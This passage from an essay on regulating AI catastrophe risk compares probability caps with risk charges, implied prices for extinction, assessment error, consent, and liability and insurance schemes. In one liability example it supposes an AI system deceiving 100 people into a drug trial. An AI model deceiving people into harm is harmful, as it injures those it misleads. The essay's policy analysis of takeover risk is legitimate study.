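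This argument succeeds only if a future run by AI would be roughly as valuable as one with humans in it. An AI-run future might contain no consciousness, or be devoted to things that hardly matter. The essay replies that there is no good reason to think only biological beings can have moral value. But even conscious AI systems could build a much worse civilisation than humans would have. Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk allowed for this, since it covered both the destruction of intelligent life from Earth and any permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Whether an AI takeover would be such a loss depends on the AI, and even a small chance of one would restore the astronomical numbers.

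The essay's second argument is that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years, so supporters of delay would have to show that it permanently improves the future rather than just postponing a transition to AI control that will happen anyway. This objection is serious if the delay does nothing for safety, but weaker if the delay prevents human extinction, because extinction is permanent whatever else is uncertain.

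The essay would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. At 62 million deaths a year, the first judgement implies that extinction is at least as bad as 620 million deaths, and the second that it is no worse than 62 billion. The 8.2 billion people now alive fall between these bounds, so both judgements fit the view that extinction is exactly as bad as the death of everyone now alive. Someone who counted even a trillion future people would accept the ten-year delay too.

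The longtermist argument gives much less support to a cap that blocks AI permanently. If humanity could have a long and good future without AI, it would lose little by forgoing AI, and even a small risk would be a reason to refuse. But if only advanced AI could make such a future possible, forgoing it would be nearly as bad as extinction, and under the general formula with K = 0, a launch would be justified at almost any risk short of certain catastrophe. A fixed limit of 1 in 100 million could therefore be acceptable to a longtermist if safety research eventually met it, but could forfeit most of the future's value if research never did.

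## Whether the implied price is anyone's valuation of catastrophe

A longtermist could support a very strict cap because extinction would destroy an enormous future. Others could support the same cap without putting the loss from extinction anywhere near the implied price, perhaps because they distrust the risk estimates or think it wrong to endanger people who never agreed to it. The cap would still imply a price for catastrophe even if none of its supporters valued catastrophe that way.

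### Flawed risk assessments

A regulator never sees a system's true risk, only an assessment of it, and the assessment may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

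Suppose a safety report puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flawed argument then contributes a risk of 1 in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the reported one.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all received the scrutiny that top journals get. Mistakes happen in high-stakes physics too. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out the contribution of lithium-7. A particle collider at Brookhaven ran for five years before anyone noticed a gap in the argument that it couldn't destroy the Earth, though the corrected argument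 also found a very low risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance of a mistake in the physics is vastly greater.

A strict cap on assessed risk may therefore be a safety margin. Suppose a regulator refuses a $12 trillion system with an assessed risk of 1 in a million. If the assessment is right, the refusal implies a price of at least $12 quintillion for catastrophe. But if there is a 1 percent chance that the assessment is flawed, and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe if it is, the real risk is about 1 in 10,000. The implied price then falls to about $120 quadrillion, only 1.5 times the $82 quadrillion value of everyone now alive.

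This correction works for a choice between launching and not launching, but it can fail for a choice between two versions of a system. If the same flaw could affect both assessments, it adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk of each version and barely changes the difference between them. A developer who gives up $1 billion to reduce the assessed risk from 2 in a million to 1 in a million still pays about $1 quadrillion per catastrophe avoided. Beyond a certain point, a stricter cap on assessed risk adds very little safety. A second, independent argument that the system is safe helps more than a stricter cap. The collider's safety analysis, for example, gave three reasons why a black hole would be harmless, each meant to hold even if the ones before it failed.

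Assessment error can't explain every cap. When an estimate is extremely low, almost any mistake means the real risk is higher, but a small chance of a flaw hardly changes an estimate of 10 percent.

### Estimates too unreliable to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on these probabilities at all. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics and thousands of smaller impacts. Forecasters of AI extinction have no similar record or theory, and they disagree enormously. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it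 at least a hundred times lower.

Track records can't show whom to believe. If a forecaster knew the true probability of every event but never reported a figure below 1 percent, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show, by one standard scoring rule, that this forecaster was worse than one who reported the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

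The usual reply is that governments have to decide anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large trials to support their warnings before the launch that destroyed it. Doing nothing is also a choice, and rough estimates are all anyone has to base a decision on. Katja Grace, writing on World Spirit Sock Puppet, adds that investors constantly price one-off events, such as the bankruptcy of a particular company. But investors lose money when they are wrong, and nobody could collect on a correct forecast of extinction.

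Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice has the same problem. They would reject restrictions on AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked in the comments how they could be confident of that when the risks are so uncertain.

Their objection applies to prices as well as caps, because both need an estimate of the risk. Under a cap, the regulator compares the estimate with ε. Under an expected-value rule, the regulator compares it with the benefit divided by the loss, which is 1 in 6,800 for a $12 trillion system and a loss of $82 quadrillion. If estimates for the system range from 0.1 to 10 percent, both this rule and a cap of 1 in 100 million forbid it on every estimate. With a cap of 1 percent, the decision depends on which forecaster the regulator believes. The disagreement affects the decision only if the threshold falls among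 the disputed estimates, which can happen with either kind of rule.

The objection is a bigger problem for the implied price than for the cap. The implied price is a hundred times higher if the risk is 0.1 percent than if it is 10 percent, but a regulator can enforce a cap of 1 in 100 million without knowing which figure is right.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests that analysts stop asking for a single probability. CSET, the research centre that published the brief, describes an alternative that uses two numbers, belief and plausibility. Roughly, belief measures how far the evidence supports an event, and plausibility how far it fails to rule the event out. A regulator could require the plausibility of catastrophe to stay below the cap. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, which is different from putting a high price on catastrophe.

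Expected-value rules have another weakness, which Narayanan and Kapoor compare to Pascal's wager. If the loss includes every future life, even a tiny risk can outweigh any benefit. If a trillion future people are valued at $10,000 quadrillion, the rule would forbid a system worth $12 trillion if its risk exceeded about 1 in 830,000. The limit would keep falling as more people were counted. A probability cap doesn't change with the size of the loss, so people who disagree about how to value future generations can still agree on it.

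### Rights and consent

Some people would support a cap because they think imposing a grave risk on others without their agreement is wrong, even when the benefits are large. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases a duty to regulate AI on the human right to life. For a similar reason, Häggström demands majority consent before anyone builds superintelligence. On this view, the cap marks where a duty begins, and nobody intended it as an exchange rate between money and lives.

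Such a duty can't forbid all risk, since even driving to work might kill someone. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to permit some risks. Either a risk violates rights only above some threshold, or rights can be overridden if the victims are compensated. Nobody could compensate the victims of extinction, which leaves the threshold, a probability cap. But the paper concludes that the right against risk imposition seems untenable unless someone can explain where the threshold should be.

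The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks no threshold will work. On his blog, Fake Nous, he argues that an absolute prohibition, such as one on killing an innocent person, rules out almost everything if it covers every risk of killing, and hardly ever applies if it covers only certain death. A threshold avoids both results, but *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) argues that it can permit each of two acts while forbidding the pair. For example, the $10 trillion project passes a 1 percent cap only when split in two.

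*Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) tries to defend the right against risk imposition by distinguishing a risk's probability from its normalcy, which is roughly whether the harm would need a special explanation if it happened. If the right is better understood in terms of normalcy, a probability such as 1 in a million is the wrong way to express it.

Economists can reply that a refusal reveals a trade-off whatever the regulator's motive. A regulator who turns down $12 trillion of benefits to avoid a 1 in 3 million risk of extinction gives up benefits at a rate of $36 quintillion per catastrophe avoided. People who lose those benefits may reasonably ask whether the protection is worth it.

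But a bound inferred from the regulator's behaviour need not be the reason for that behaviour. If the regulator valued extinction at $36 quintillion, its other decisions would reflect that. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1 in a billion a year for a large asteroid impact. If the impact would end humanity, the regulator should be willing to spend up to $36 billion a year to remove the risk. At the $1.2 sextillion implied by refusing the same system under a cap of 1 in 100 million, the figure would be $1.2 trillion a year. Someone who supports the cap but wouldn't spend that much on asteroids is either inconsistent or has another reason for the cap. That reason could be a duty not to endanger others, which wouldn't apply to asteroids because nobody causes them to hit Earth.

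How someone responds to changed circumstances can also show why they object to a launch. If everyone on Earth agreed to it, a person who objected because people had not consented would stop objecting, but a person who put a very high price on extinction would not. If the benefits doubled instead, the person who put a high price on extinction might change their mind, but the person concerned about consent would not.

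The rights argument is weaker when refusing the risk also leads to deaths. People who die during a delay, and whom AI might have saved, didn't consent to the delay either. A defender of the cap can say that killing is worse than failing to save, but few people think this holds however many lives could be saved. A defender who accepts that saving enough lives would justify a given risk has accepted an exchange rate between the two. That rate combines the loss from catastrophe with an extra weight for causing it, so it isn't a valuation of catastrophe alone.

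### What companies would misreport

A cap can also guard against companies that exaggerate the benefits of their systems. At a valuation of $82 quadrillion, an expected-value rule would allow a launch with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe only if the benefits exceeded $820 trillion. The developer would have an incentive to forecast benefits that large, and a regulator would struggle to prove the forecast wrong. A cap applies regardless of the forecast. Legislators who adopt one for this reason needn't have put any price on catastrophe.

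The developer still has a reason to understate the risk. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press outside assessors to call their systems safe, and it concedes that nobody could prove an assessor's judgement was biased. Experience would rarely expose an understated risk, because a system with a 1 percent annual risk of catastrophe has a 99 percent chance of getting through the year without one.

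Like a cap, a charge on risk rewards developers for understating their risk, but it extends that incentive to all of them. Under a 1 percent cap, a developer whose system carries a 0.5 percent risk gains nothing by reporting less, while one at 1.1 percent can gain the whole value of the launch from a small lie. If the charge is $82 quadrillion times the estimated probability of catastrophe, every developer saves $82 billion for each one-in-a-million reduction in the estimate.

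Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a survey to get honest estimates for setting such a charge. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method in which experts give their own estimates and predict what others will answer. Answers score highest when they turn out to be more common than people predicted. If most of the others answer honestly, an expert also scores best by being honest. Independent experts would outnumber developers, and the agency could leave out a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee.

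Trout warns that the method fails if the experts base their predictions on a recent survey instead of their own information. This is an obstacle for AI risk because several such surveys already exist. Narayanan and Kapoor expect forecasters to anchor on the medians published from the 2022 tournament.

### Caps against charges

Regulators of pollution face the same choice between limiting an activity and charging for it. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) is the classic analysis. If the regulator knew every cost, the right limit and the right price would produce the same result, provided that costs and benefits have the usual convex shapes. When the regulator is uncertain, the two differ because a limit fixes the quantity but not the cost of meeting it, while a price fixes the cost of the last unit but not the quantity.

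Let B″ be the slope of the marginal benefit of a good, C″ the slope of its marginal cost, and σ² the variance of the marginal cost. The advantage of a price over a limit is approximately

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²).

B″ is negative or zero because each extra unit of the good brings no more benefit than the one before, and C″ is positive because each extra unit costs more. The price is therefore better when marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and the limit is better when marginal benefit is steeper. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight might bring too few flights, which would be a disaster, so ordering the required number is safer.

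For AI, the good is a lower probability of catastrophe. Expected harm is the probability times the loss, so each one-in-a-million reduction in probability prevents the same expected harm. The marginal benefit is therefore constant (B″ = 0), and Weitzman's condition favours a charge.

The square-root curve shows why. Suppose catastrophe really is a $5 quadrillion loss, and the developer's benefits are equally likely to be half or one and a half times those on the curve, but the regulator doesn't know which. The best cap is then 1 percent, and the best charge is $5 quadrillion per unit of probability.

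| | Benefits half as large | Benefits 1.5 times as large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk under the charge | 0.25 percent | 2.25 percent | 1.25 percent |
| Benefits minus expected loss, charge | $12.5 trillion | $112.5 trillion | $62.5 trillion |
| Risk under the cap | 1 percent | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| Benefits minus expected loss, cap | $0 | $100 trillion | $50 trillion |

The charge does better because the developer takes more risk when the benefits are large and less when they are small. Some people would see that as a flaw, since the average risk of catastrophe is higher.

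The example assumes that the regulator has the right price. On the original curve, a developer who faced a charge of $500 trillion, a tenth of the correct amount, would accept a 100 percent chance of catastrophe. A cap calculated from the same wrong valuation would be just as bad, since, as Weitzman pointed out, both instruments need the same information. But a regulator can also choose a cap without a valuation, for example if almost everyone agrees that a 10 percent risk is too high. Weitzman suspected that planners would often prefer limits because they are better at avoiding very bad mistakes. He also noted that limits have an advantage when a pass-or-fail test is easier than exact measurement. It may be easier to show that a system's risk is above 1 percent than to tell whether it is 3 or 6 percent.

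With several companies, a charge also has the advantage of moving risk to wherever it brings the most benefit, as trading does under a shared cap. Weitzman found that this advantage grows with the number of producers but shrinks if their costs rise and fall together, so it would be smaller for a few AI companies with similar technology than for many unrelated polluters. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) extends the slope condition to governments that regulate separately but affect one another, assuming that their uncertainties are independent.

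Gan applies Weitzman's distinction to delay. A ceiling on monthly hazard holds the danger fixed, so development takes longer if safety research is less productive. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling delays development by 12 months if research is as productive as expected, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Rules that fix how companies divide their computing power keep development on schedule but let the danger vary. A government worried about a foreign rival might prefer these rules for their predictable schedule alone.

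### Charging for a loss that nobody could pay

A charge could come after the harm, through the courts, or beforehand. Courts can't collect damages after human extinction, and even a much smaller catastrophe could bankrupt the company that caused it. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) proposes that courts charge for near misses instead. Suppose an AI system deceives 100 people into a drug trial and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If the jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss from that risk was $2 billion. Divided among the victims, this would give each $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

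The scheme only works if near misses happen often enough. If one such deployment in ten led to a lawsuit, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion expected loss. Weil accepts that liability fails if these warning shots are unlikely. Liability also couldn't price extinction, since a 0.2 percent chance of an $82 quadrillion loss would mean damages of $164 trillion, more than any developer could pay. Trout objects that such awards might violate constitutional rights to due process, and that companies might gain more by spending on good lawyers than on safety. For catastrophes that leave survivors, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that AI companies insure one another and pass some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds.

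A charge for extinction risk has to be collected beforehand. Trout proposes charging developers a fee for each large training run, based on survey estimates of the risk, and recommends spending the revenue on safety research and other public programmes. A government agency would have to put a value on each disaster, so it would face the same dispute over how to value extinction. For a training run with a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction, the fee would be $1.3 trillion if extinction is valued as a $13 quadrillion loss and $1,000 trillion if it is valued at $10,000 quadrillion.

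Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* makes the same kind of calculation and concludes that the sums are far too large to impose. It suggests that a fine of $1 million per person per day would be enough to deter people from frontier AI work. Such a fine might well work, but a fine meant to stop an activity altogether is a ban with a penalty, and its size doesn't measure the value of preventing extinction.

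A full charge would also work much like a cap. At $82 quadrillion per extinction, a company that could pay at most $1 trillion could afford a risk of only about 1 in 82,000, however much its system would benefit everyone else. A richer company might still refuse a worthwhile launch, because it would pay for all the risk but keep only part of the benefit. If it kept a tenth of a $12 trillion gain, it would launch only at a risk below 1 in 68,000, although the whole gain would justify a risk of up to 1 in 6,800. Weil would address this by subsidising kinds of AI that benefit other people.

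Governments could instead tax something easier to measure than risk, but a poor substitute can make matters worse. American nuclear operators paid indemnity fees based on a plant's maximum power, which, as Trout points out, gave them no reason to run the plant more carefully. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models charges on AI capacity in two sectors and finds that a charge on the wrong sector suppresses the activity that reduces risk. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list problems of measurement and leakage, but note that a tax could at least pay for regulators.

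### The implied price as a check

A regulator can keep a probability cap and still use the implied price to test it. Weitzman suggested a similar use for his formula, which leaves out political and legal considerations but can show how much a decision based on them costs.

The $12 trillion system has an assessed risk of 1 in a million, but its real risk, after allowing for flaws in the assessment, is about 1 in 10,000. If extinction is valued at $82 quadrillion, the expected loss is $8.2 trillion, so a regulator that refuses the system gives up $3.8 trillion more than this valuation can justify. The regulator can then ask whether the missing consent of the people at risk, or the danger that the developer has understated the risk, justifies giving up that $3.8 trillion. That question is hard, but easier to debate than whether avoiding extinction is worth $12 quintillion.

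The check is more revealing when the implied price is below the usual valuations of catastrophe. Doubts about assessments and duties to people who haven't consented both favour a stricter cap, which implies a higher price, so they can explain a high price but not a low one. The AI Futures Project's monthly cap implies a low price for most plausible sizes of the benefit, so its defence has to rest on how much more dangerous the world would become if China took the lead.

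The check can't detect small mistakes, because forecasters disagree so widely about the risk that a cap may be about right even if it seems three times too strict. If a cap still seems ten thousand times too strict after correction for assessment error, it needs a justification other than the value of the lives at stake.
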